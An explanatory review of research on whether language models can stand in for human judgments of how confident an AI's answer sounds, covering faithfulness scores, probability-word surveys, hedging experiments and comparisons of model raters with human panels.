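# Can language models stand in for human judgments of how confident an AI sounds?

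## What it means for an AI to sound confident, and why models are asked to measure it

Perceived confidence is how sure of its answer an AI seems to a reader who sees only the answer. It depends heavily on wording. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, put factual questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One question was who produced the film *No Clue*. The ordinary reply was "The producer of 'No Clue' was Carl Bessai." When the prompt included an instruction to show any uncertainty and a few examples of how to do it, the reply was "I'm not certain, but I believe Carl Bessai was the producer". Both replies make the same claim, but the second adds hedges, words that lower the certainty of a statement, and most readers would take it as less sure.

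A reader can't tell from either reply how sure the model was, which is called its internal confidence, so researchers have to measure it another way. Yona and colleagues put the same question to the model 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the first. If 8 of the 20 name someone else, internal confidence is 0.60. Other researchers estimate it from token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it might produce next. Whether Bessai really produced the film is a separate question that can be checked in the credits.

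An answer can have any combination of perceived confidence, internal confidence and correctness. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a model that learned from conspiracy channels and now repeats some falsehood every time. Its internal confidence is high, so if it also sounds sure, its wording accurately reflects that confidence even though the answer is wrong. They call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge will remove them. Calibration, the older and more familiar standard, compares confidence with correctness. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it holds with confidence 0.45 are right about 45% of the time (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*).

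Readers do not judge a model's internal confidence very well from its ordinary prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question and a model's explanation of its answer, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the models' own probabilities ranked the correct one higher about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with about 59 to 60% for the participants' estimates and 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants could have drawn on their own knowledge, but they seem to have had little, since they answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with GPT-3.5's help, and the model alone answered 52% correctly.

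### How a model gives the score

Researchers usually measure perceived confidence by having another language model, called a model rater, score how assertive a text sounds. This decisiveness score ranges from 0 to 1.

Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra as the rater. They prompted it to extract each claim in an answer and score how likely the claim is to be true, going only by the answer and paying special attention to hedges. The prompt includes scored examples, in which a claim about a television episode prefaced by "I think" gets 0.8, and an answer that says it could be either of two episodes gets 0.5 for each. The new question and answer come last, and the rater returns a claim and a number. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, used one prompt to extract the claims and another to score them, and chose their rater and prompt wording by how well the scores tracked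 human ratings.

Researchers do not all ask the same question in their prompts, though. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, have the rater judge assertiveness, which they define as "how strongly and confidently the statement presents its arguments". This differs slightly from how likely a claim sounds, because an angry comment can be forceful without persuading anyone that it is true. One of their examples, an angry comment about climate policy, has an assertiveness score of 0.779.

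Another of their examples states that there is "little chance" that anyone other than a certain Peruvian novelist directed a film. The sentence expresses near certainty that the novelist did, yet its score is 0.129. That score seems to have been carried over from the phrase "little chance" alone, which the same paper lists at 0.13, without accounting for the rest of the sentence. One odd example out of eleven may do little harm. The scores also depend on a convention, used in both prompts, that a reply which declines to answer scores 1.0, although few people would call "I don't know" a confident answer. Yona and colleagues leave such replies out of their results.

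Researchers mostly use models instead of people for this rating because there are so many answers to rate. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of 10 datasets, which makes about 160,000 answers for a single prompt, and they tried several prompts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of labeling hate speech in TikTok comments, reports a cost of $0.083 per human label and about $0.001 per label from GPT-5.2. At those prices, rating each of the 160,000 answers once would cost around $13,000 with people and $160 with the model. Having ten people rate each answer would cost about $133,000.

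Collecting human labels is also wasteful and slow. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared how well people and models work out whom "they" refers to, had to exclude 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, and people took one to two hours per 100 examples.

Whether a model saves much money depends on which one is used. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of crowdworkers at £0.41 per example, with three people labeling each. It estimates at most $0.0025 per example for a model on the researchers' own machines, but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. Those estimates assume about 10,000 tokens per example, and a decisiveness prompt is much shorter, so it would cost less. Gani and colleagues cut the cost further by scoring 20 texts in one call. None of these price comparisons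 covers confidence ratings, but there is little reason to expect very different results for them.

### Where the score goes

The decisiveness score is mostly an ingredient. Yona and colleagues compare it with internal confidence to get what they call faithfulness: whether an answer sounds as sure as the model is. Later work, including that of Gani and colleagues, writes the comparison for a single statement as

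F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is the decisiveness score and C is internal confidence. For an answer with several claims, Yona and colleagues average the gaps |D − C| and subtract the average from 1. A perfect match gives F = 1. A flat answer (D = 1) from a model with internal confidence 0.60 gives F = 0.60. Too much hedging lowers F in the same way as too little.

Now suppose the model rater is slightly off. The answering model's internal confidence is 0.60 and people rate its answer at 0.60, but the rater gives it 0.75. The reported F is 1 − |0.75 − 0.60| = 0.85 when it should be 1, so the answering model loses 0.15 even though its wording matched its confidence.

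The same rater error can also inflate a model's score. Suppose people also hear 0.60 confidence in a second model's answer, but its internal confidence is 0.75. The model hedges too much, and its true F is 0.85. The rater again scores the answer at 0.75, so the reported F is a perfect 1. The same error on both models has reversed their ranking.

A rater error of 0.15 is about as large as the biggest improvement in the study by Yona and colleagues. They summarize each model by averaging F with equal weight on each level of internal confidence. A model that always answers flatly gets 0.5 on this measure. Without special instructions, the 2024 models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and the best result with any prompt was 0.70. Newer models have long since replaced those, but the scores still give a sense of scale. Over a whole dataset, the error partly cancels, because it lowers the scores of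 answers that overclaim and raises the scores of answers that underclaim. How much it cancels depends on the mix of the two, which is what the researcher was trying to measure.

C, the model's internal confidence, is also uncertain. Gani and colleagues measured it in three ways on the same reasoning traces, the working-out that some models write before they answer. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, average internal confidence was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the method. F therefore depends on two uncertain inputs, C and D, and only D concerns readers.

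Human readers' judgment is the sensible standard for D, at least for now. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, and readers' judgments might then be unnecessary. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each epistemic marker (any wording that signals high or low certainty), they computed the average internal confidence behind it, then checked whether that value held up on new questions. For GPT-5, the values were off by an average of 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets, so a reader who learned what the model's markers meant on one topic would be misled on the next.

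Knowing how confident a phrase sounds matters more now that models are being trained to express their uncertainty faithfully. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, reward a model when the confidence number it states matches the agreement among its resampled answers. Another step then turns each number into a hedge. If that step misjudges how confident a phrase sounds to people, every answer that uses the phrase will convey the wrong level of confidence.

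### What a stand-in has to reproduce

A model that replaces human raters may have to reproduce the average human rating, the spread of ratings across people, or the effect of wording on what people do, and each of these abilities needs separate evidence.

Faithfulness scores require the mean rating that a human panel would give, but that mean can depend on who is on the panel. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares one set of model scores for 1,600 machine-written summaries with ratings from two panels. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings were not just noise, since their average was reliable (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A claim that a rater matches "people" therefore needs to specify which people.

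The spread of ratings matters because the average may not match any reader's judgment. If half of an answer's readers rate its confidence at 0.30 and the other half at 0.90, the mean is 0.60, and a model that returns 0.60 matches the panel's average but is off by 0.30 for every reader. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats the spread as a separate prediction target. For yes-or-no judgments, if a share p of people say yes, the variance is p(1 − p). Panels with 20% and 80% saying yes both have variance 0.16, so a model can predict the amount of disagreement perfectly and still get the majority answer wrong. Evaluating a model therefore requires comparing the whole distribution, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) does for human and model judgments of emotion.

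How sure an answer sounds is even further removed from what people do after reading it. Testing whether "I'm not certain" makes readers check the film's credits, for example, means comparing readers who see the phrase with readers who don't. A model can match the answers within each group and still get the difference between them wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate the participants in a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. On individual answers, the models were nearly as accurate as simple regressions, missing by 24 to 26 points out of 100 against 23 to 24. On the effects of the experiment's messages, they missed by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Estimates of the effects were hardly better in countries where the simulated answers were more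 realistic (a rank correlation of 0.10 between the two errors). The experiment tested climate messages rather than hedges, but the same reasoning applies, so a rater could be excellent at judging how sure an answer sounds and still be of very little use for predicting who will act on it.

### Measuring the miss

Papers that compare a model rater with people mostly report a few standard measures. Correlation describes whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means they do so perfectly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. The usual version, Pearson's, uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring direction. Mean squared error squares each error before averaging, so large errors count for more. Signed error, or bias, shows whether the model tends to score higher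 or lower than people do.

Here are two invented raters scoring four answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Correlation with panel | Mean absolute error | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | |
| Rater A | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Rater B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Rater A scores every answer 0.15 too high, but its correlation is still perfect. Pearson's formula subtracts each rater's mean from its scores before comparing them, which removes any constant offset. Rater A is therefore ideal for a study that only ranks answers by how sure they sound. The offset is a problem for F, which uses the level of D. Anyone who knows about the offset can subtract 0.15 to make Rater A exact, but no single correction repairs Rater B.

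Both raters have a mean squared error of 0.0225. A rater that got three answers exactly right and missed the fourth by 0.60 would have the same mean absolute error, 0.15, but a mean squared error of 0.09, four times as high.

Offsets of this size do occur. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), two model judges, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 595 items with a correlation of 0.895 and an average difference of 0.122. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the offset alongside agreement.

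Two models can also agree with each other more than either agrees with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.531 between two small model judges, but correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 between those judges and the human ratings. The weaker judge, LLaMA-3-8B, differed from the human ratings by 27.71 points on average, with an average signed error of +23.04, so most of its error came from giving higher scores than people did.

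## How people judge confidence from wording

Intelligence agencies wanted to attach numbers to words like "probably" long before AI researchers did. In 1964 Sherman Kent, then at the CIA, published a scale that assigned ranges of probability to a few such words. Kent was proposing what the words ought to mean, whereas psychologists and statisticians have more often asked people what numbers they associate with them.

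### Surveys of probability words

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) gathered the average answers from 20 such studies, covering 52 expressions. The participants were mostly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies differed in their instructions and in how they asked for the number, but their averages were still close for most expressions. The averages were also stable over 20 years, and translation into other languages changed them only mildly.

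On average, people read "always" as 98%, "certain" as 95%, and both "never" and "impossible" as 1%. If people read even "certain" as 95%, a human panel may well rate an unhedged answer below the 1.0 it gets by convention in faithfulness scores.

Mosteller and Youtz also found a rule of thumb for adding "very" or a negation such as "un-" to a phrase. Both halve the phrase's distance from its end of the scale, and a negation also moves it to the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points below 100%, then "very likely" should mean 85% and "unlikely" should mean 15%. "Unlikely" is therefore a stronger word than "likely", because it is 35 points from 50% while "likely" is only 20. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same asymmetry in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, where positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negatives, except for those using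 the word "chance". They asked for the best single number for a phrase, the range of numbers it could cover, and the phrases that would suit a given number, and the answers were highly consistent.

Individuals differ much more than these averages do. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, an internet survey that Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider ran mainly among undergraduates, the middle half of respondents put "probably" between 60% and 75%, "unlikely" between 10% and 30%, and "we believe" between 65% and 85%. Of these phrases, "we believe" is the closest to how chatbots hedge. In Gemini's rating prompt, a claim prefaced by "I think" is scored 0.8, which is toward the top of the range for "we believe".

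Averages can be stable despite this spread because individual differences mostly cancel out. *How do we perceive probability words?* (2022), which reanalyzes the Illinois survey, uses 123 responses. The middle half of the answers for "probably" spans 15 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if the answers roughly follow a bell curve. The average of 123 answers would then typically be off by about 1 point (11 divided by the square root of 123), and the average of ten answers by about 3.5. Two respondents picked at random would still differ by 12 or 13 points on average.

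The bell curve only approximates people's answers, because people favor round numbers. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz by Adam Kucharski, comparing pairs of phrases and giving a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that more than half of the percentages were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. Because human answers are this coarse, it matters little whether a model rater returns 0.73 or 0.75 for one reader's impression of a phrase.

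Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as the word with distinctly different meanings for different people. Ulmer and colleagues reported readings of it from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A plausible reason is that some people take the word literally, to mean only that something isn't ruled out, while others take it to mean that the thing may well happen. If so, the 42% average could describe both readings poorly.

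Context also matters, although it isn't clear how much. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) surveys this research, partly for people interested in AI systems. Ulmer and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Wallsten and colleagues in which participants took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it referred to a common event than to a rare one. Severity has a similar effect. People read "possible" as more likely when it was about deafness than insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally prevalent. Mosteller and Youtz, however, judged the effects of context to be mild. Both could be right if context changes how people read particular sentences but doesn't move the averages of a whole survey very far. In that case, a lookup table of phrases would work tolerably for a large, mixed set of answers but less well for a set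 about, say, rare diseases.

Respondents in these surveys also judge how likely an event is, while a decisiveness score is supposed to measure how confident the speaker sounds. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words Dataset*, which has 75 responses, respondents hear that it is "almost certain it will rain tomorrow" and give the probability of rain. A forecaster can be completely sure that the chance of rain is 30%, so a low probability doesn't imply low confidence. The two judgments are closer for a question like who produced a film, because the matter is already settled and the only uncertainty is the speaker's. The surveys are therefore a better guide to hedges in factual answers than to hedges in forecasts, where a rater has to work out whether "a small chance" describes the world or the model's doubts about it.

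### Length and first-person hedges

In a whole answer, hedges are only one of the things that can affect how confident it sounds. In their second experiment, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the confidence stated in the models' explanations and the length of those explanations. Each explanation said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and was either long, short, or just the statement of confidence with no reasons. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statements had about 9.

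Participants estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Their estimates were lower for "not sure" than for "somewhat sure", and lower for "somewhat sure" than for "sure", for all three models and both kinds of question. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, were above 100 each time. Short explanations raised estimates above those for bare statements (Bayes factor above 100), and long explanations raised them further (Bayes factor 25). Yet participants' estimates ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

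Neither manipulation fully isolated what it was meant to test. Going from a bare statement to a short explanation adds reasons as well as words. Only the comparison between short and long explanations comes close to testing length alone, and even there the longer ones can contain more reasons. The hedged explanations also tended to include arguments for doubt. In one physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the "not sure" version included a suggestion that the carts might not be moving in the same direction afterward. A reader who lost confidence there could have been responding to that argument rather than to the hedged wording.

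Steyvers and colleagues then used these ratings to simulate explanations whose wording followed the model's own confidence. They kept only the ratings where the confidence expressed in the explanation matched the model's probability, low with low, medium with medium, and so on. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers better than with the models' ordinary explanations. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Nobody used a system that hedged this way throughout, but the result is good evidence that readers pick up the information in a hedge when there is any.

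Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) controlled the wording more tightly in *I'm Not Sure, But*. In a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In another group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in a third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", and the rest of the answer was the same.

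Participants rated their confidence in the AI's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.95 in the group that saw no hedges, 3.66 in the group that saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure", and 3.80 in the group that saw impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear". Only the first-person group was significantly below the group without hedges, and the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other. Within the hedged groups, first-person hedges lowered confidence in an answer from 3.88 to 3.44 and impersonal ones from 3.95 to 3.65, and both drops were significant. Answers without a hedge got about the same confidence in all three groups, so there is little sign that hedging some answers lowered confidence in the others.

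On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' confidence in the answer fell from 0.72 to 0.61 with the first-person hedge. This conversion from a five-point scale is rough, but 0.61 is still high for an answer that opens with "I'm not sure". Participants were probably rating the answer rather than how sure the AI seemed. They could see links to sources and a fluent paragraph of medical detail, and they could believe an answer that the AI seemed to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues' question also measured this, so both experiments are evidence about how hedges affect readers' belief in an answer. A researcher who used such ratings as the human standard for D would be measuring something slightly different from how sure the answer sounds.

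### Knowing that an AI is answering

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, asked participants directly how confident an agent seemed. Their seven preregistered experiments compared agents that behaved identically but differed in what participants believed them to be. The agents wrote nothing, however. In the basic task, participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how confident they thought it had been. Each participant watched both a supposed person and a supposed machine, and the same rules generated the accuracy and speed of both.

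| Task and description of the machine | Perceived confidence, person | Perceived confidence, machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, human-like timing, "robot" | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Finding a pattern, machine-like timing, "robot" | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Finding a pattern, machine-like timing, "computer algorithm" | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Choosing the larger or smaller country by population, "computer algorithm" | 59.1 | 63.2 |
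| Naming the emotion on a face, "computer algorithm" | 70.3 | 69.9 |

The machine seemed more confident than the person in every task with a right answer, by 8 to 12 points for the images and 4 points for general knowledge. There was no overall difference for emotions, because whichever agent participants watched second seemed more confident, and the effects of the two orders canceled out.

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people judge machines to be more confident on tasks they expect machines to do well. They tested this by showing participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second phase, both algorithms were right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1). Since both were algorithms, the difference must come from what participants had learned about their ability.

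The general-knowledge task is the closest to what chatbots do, and its gap of 4 points would be 0.04 on the decisiveness scale, which is small compared with the rater error of 0.15 in the earlier worked example. It is unclear whether the gap carries over to written answers, because a paragraph of prose offers many more clues to confidence than a highlighted choice, and these could weaken or strengthen the label's effect. The gap may also change with time. Colombatto and Fleming registered the first experiment in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the last in September 2024. If perceived confidence depends on how able people think AI is, ratings from those years may not hold for readers who have since used much better systems.

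Participants judged both people and machines to be more confident when they chose faster. A model rater that gets only the finished text lacks this clue, which a reader watching a chatbot reply has. Participants also saw more confidence in correct choices than in incorrect ones in the first experiment (55.3 against 44.6), even after allowing for speed. They could see the images themselves, so they often had a view on who was right. In the population task, too, easier questions made an agent seem more confident when it was correct and less confident when it was wrong. This looks like a human form of prior-knowledge bias, the tendency to perceive more confidence in a statement one believes. A model rater with this bias could still match human judgments, but only if it had the bias to the same degree and about the same facts, which is unlikely for a model that knows far more than the people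 on the panel.

### Honesty and competence

An AI that hedges might seem more honest, less capable, or both. These are judgments about the system, and they need not match how confident a particular answer sounds. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiments with a confidence slider, perceived confidence had correlations of 0.26 to 0.44 with ratings of the agent's competence and 0.21 to 0.38 with ratings of its trustworthiness. Even the highest correlation leaves about four fifths of the variation in competence ratings unexplained, so ratings of confidence and competence are poor substitutes for each other.

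Kim and colleagues measured trust in two ways after the medical questions. People who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" on half of the answers were less willing to use the system, but they thought it was about as trustworthy as the other groups did. Trust beliefs, meaning how trustworthy people thought the system was, averaged 3.90 out of 5 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones. Willingness to use the system was 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones, but 2.91 with first-person hedges, significantly below both, which is a sensible reaction to a search engine that is often unsure.

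The measure of trust beliefs averages responses to six statements, and the underlying concept combines ability, good intentions and integrity. If hedging made the system seem more honest but less able, the two changes could cancel out, so the flat average doesn't prove that hedging affects neither impression.

Participants' explanations suggest that people interpret hedges differently. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it found conflicting information. A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability or wanting "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". With first-person hedges, 20.7% blamed the AI's own limits, compared with 7.4% for impersonal hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or unreliable sources (51.5% against 41.3%). Two hedges that sound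 about equally unsure can therefore give different impressions of the system's competence.

There is little direct evidence on honesty. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about labels showing a chatbot's confidence. One took a low-confidence label as a sign of openness, as if the makers were saying "we want to let you at least know we're trying". Another said a wrong answer marked as high confidence would make them very angry, and they would probably stop using AI. Similarly, research on human speakers shows, according to Ulmer and colleagues, that confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, and that trust in hedged statements lasts better.

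Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people gives the claim that hedging protects an AI's credibility less support than the interviews would suggest. They varied the topic, whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and whether it came with a confidence label, a percentage, hedged language, sources or nothing. The indicators had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy that disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People may feel more strongly about a confident error when discussing it in an interview than when they encounter one in a short experiment, or a single exchange may not be enough for a reputation to form. For now, most of the evidence for the claim comes from studies of people talking to people.

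### What a survey can fix as a reference

A word survey can establish the order of two phrases when their ranges are far apart. The middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30% for "unlikely" and from 60% to 75% for "probably", so a model that ranked "unlikely" higher would be clearly wrong. The ranges for "probably" and "we believe" (65% to 85%) overlap, so a model could reasonably order those two differently from a given reader.

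Survey data can also provide an average for a stated population and a stated question. When the polling company YouGov asked Britons to place 16 words on a scale from 0 to 10, "likely" averaged 6.65. That falls well within the Illinois students' range for "probably", and Reagan and colleagues had found that expressions built on "probable" and "likely" were equivalent in meaning. A researcher could use about 0.67 as a reference for "likely" with some assurance, provided the raters are similar people answering a similar question about ordinary events.

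Sometimes a community needs a shared definition of a phrase more than an average of people's interpretations. British intelligence analysts, Kucharski notes, officially use "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40% to 50%, regardless of how the general public interprets it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, started from how people use such phrases and chose the numerical range for each that gave the most agreement between writers and readers. For climate science, their list of ranges worked better than the official one of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Such a list could reduce misunderstanding by helping an AI choose its hedges, but a rater that simply returned the list's values would miss the misunderstandings that remain.

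Researchers need to choose the panel's question as carefully as its members. Warren and colleagues' interviewees took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it matched its source, and several switched between meanings within one interview. If a panel is asked only "How confident is this AI?", its average rating could be stable and still combine answers to three different questions. Asking how sure the AI seems of its answer, regardless of whether it is right, comes closer to measuring perceived confidence. Researchers also have to decide whether the instructions should tell raters that an AI wrote the text.

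Even with all of that specified, people assign different values to the same phrase. Suppose a model whose internal confidence is 0.60 hedges an answer with "probably". If a reader takes "probably" to mean 60%, the wording matches the model's confidence exactly and F is 1. If another reader takes it to mean 75%, the model has overclaimed and F is 0.85. Both readings are within the middle half of the Illinois responses, and neither is a misreading. If researchers keep the individual ratings as well as their mean, they can report how much F varies across readers and check whether a model rater's error is large or small compared with the ordinary disagreement between two people.

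## What probability words mean to people and to models

A language model that scores how confident an answer sounds should at least give "probably" and "unlikely" roughly the same probabilities as people do. Researchers can easily test this by asking a model the questions from the human surveys. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful version of this test, in which people and ten models judged the same sentences.

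### The same sentences for people and models

Each sentence reports what a named person believes, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today." The researchers combined 14 expressions, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", with 60 everyday statements that an outsider can't check, such as that the speaker's boss owns a blue car. Participants rated the probability of each statement from the speaker's point of view, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The final sample was 94 native English speakers in the United States. Each judged 28 sentences, two per expression, for a total of 188 answers per expression.

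This design comes closer to measuring perceived confidence than surveys of isolated words do. Participants judge how sure Sonia is rather than how likely rain is, and because they know nothing about the boss's car, they can base their judgment only on the wording.

The models received almost the same instructions, along with two worked examples. The models included the spring 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and several smaller models that anyone can download. For each sentence, the researchers used each model's most probable answer.

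Each response's score is its proportional agreement, which is the chance that it matches the answer of a randomly chosen person. If 20% of people answer 70 for "likely", for example, a model that answers 70 scores 20. A rater's overall score is the average over its responses and over the 14 expressions. People disagree so much that the best possible overall score is only 27.6, which a rater would get by always giving the most common human answer. The highest score of any model was 60.6 for "almost certain" but only 15.4 for "possible".

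| Rater | Proportional agreement | Mean absolute error (points) | Width of the middle half of answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest human answer | 27.6 | | 0 |
| Gemini | 25.4 | 4.09 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 4.64 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 23.6 | 5.56 | 1.92 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 7.20 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 5.58 | 3.85 |
| Average individual | 17.6 | 8.91 | 15.0 (whole panel) |
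| Gemma (2B) | 8.1 | 20.17 | 23.08 |

Seven of the ten models agreed with the panel significantly better than the average individual did. Only the two weakest, Gemma (2B) and OLMo (7B), did not give higher numbers to expressions that people find more certain.

### Why the commonest answer wins

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-4 understands "probable" better than most people do, but part of its lead is arithmetic. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the shares of people who give each answer. Two people drawn at random then match with probability

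p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

which is a weighted average of the shares. A rater that always gives the commonest answer matches a random person with probability equal to the largest share, and no average of the shares can exceed that.

For example, suppose that 30% of people read a phrase as 60, 40% as 70 and 30% as 80. The average person scores 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.34. A rater that always says 70 scores 0.40. A rater that says 60, 70 and 80 in the same proportions as people do would also score 0.34, which is lower than the score for always saying 70.

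Proportional agreement therefore rewards uniform answers, and the better models in the table gave very uniform ones. The middle half of human answers to an expression spanned 15 points on average, against 1.15 for GPT-4. Belem and colleagues also let the OpenAI models' answers vary at random according to the models' own probabilities. ChatGPT's spread rose from 4.62 to 9 points, but GPT-4's stayed at 1.15. GPT-4o's rose to 39, which may be an artifact, because the analysis counted any probability assigned to a non-numeric answer as an answer of −1. Models that simulate survey respondents show a similar lack of variety.

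For a decisiveness score, homogeneity does little harm as long as the model's single answer is close to the panel's mean. Mean absolute error measures that distance directly, and it can rank raters differently than proportional agreement does. GPT-4o has lower proportional agreement than Mixtral 8x22B (18.9 against 21.8) but a smaller error (5.58 points against 7.20). If people split evenly between 60 and 70, a model that answers 65 scores low on proportional agreement, even though 65 is the mean a researcher wants.

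The errors also give a rough idea of how many people it would take to match each model. An individual's average for an expression was 8.91 points from the panel's average, and averaging the answers of n people divides that error by about the square root of n. GPT-4's error of 4.64 points is therefore about the same as that of four people averaged together, and Gemini's 4.09 is about the same as that of five. A panel of ten would have a smaller error than either model. This comparison slightly favors the models because each person answered only two sentences per expression while each model answered 60, so more of the human error is noise.

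### Statements known to be true or false

In the examples so far, nobody could know whether the statements were true, but a rater of AI answers often knows whether an answer is right. Belem and colleagues illustrate how this knowledge can matter with two headlines that ChatGPT wrote in June 2024 for passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". The headline about human activity as the main driver of climate change began "Scientists Conclude", while the one about early vaccination and autism was "Study Suggests Possible Link". The passages expressed the same degree of certainty, but ChatGPT agreed with the first claim and disagreed with the second.

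To measure this effect, the researchers turned 30 easy trivia questions into 60 statements, one true and one false for each question. In one pair, the Mona Lisa is by Leonardo da Vinci in the true statement and by Tintoretto in the false one. The models and a separate group of 89 people judged what speakers believed about these statements. The researchers also asked four of the models directly whether each statement was true. GPT-4 recognized all the true statements and 93% of the false ones.

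Proportional agreement fell by 0.9 points for people and by an average of 4.3 points for the models. The six leading models also gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, although the speaker's wording was the same. People showed a much smaller difference. The size of this prior-knowledge bias depends heavily on the expression. The average gap between true and false statements was 5.7 points for "uncertain" and 49.5 points for "possible". "Possible" is vague even compared with the other expressions, so raters may rely more on their own knowledge to interpret it. The gaps also tended to be larger for positive expressions such as "likely" than for their opposites.

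The direction of the gap is well supported, but its size is not very certain, and the average of 7 points may be too low. On 400 further statements from school science tests, all models but one showed gaps of 5.9 to 17.3 points, which the paper describes as smaller than those in the main experiment. When the researchers let answers vary at random, the gaps on the trivia statements were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

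A validation study can easily miss the bias. GPT-4's mean absolute error was smaller on the trivia statements than on the uncheckable ones (3.84 points against 4.64). The error compares averages over all the statements that use an expression. Half of those statements were true and half were false, so numbers that were too high for one half offset numbers that were too low for the other. Studies that check a model rater against people should compute the signed error separately for right and wrong answers.

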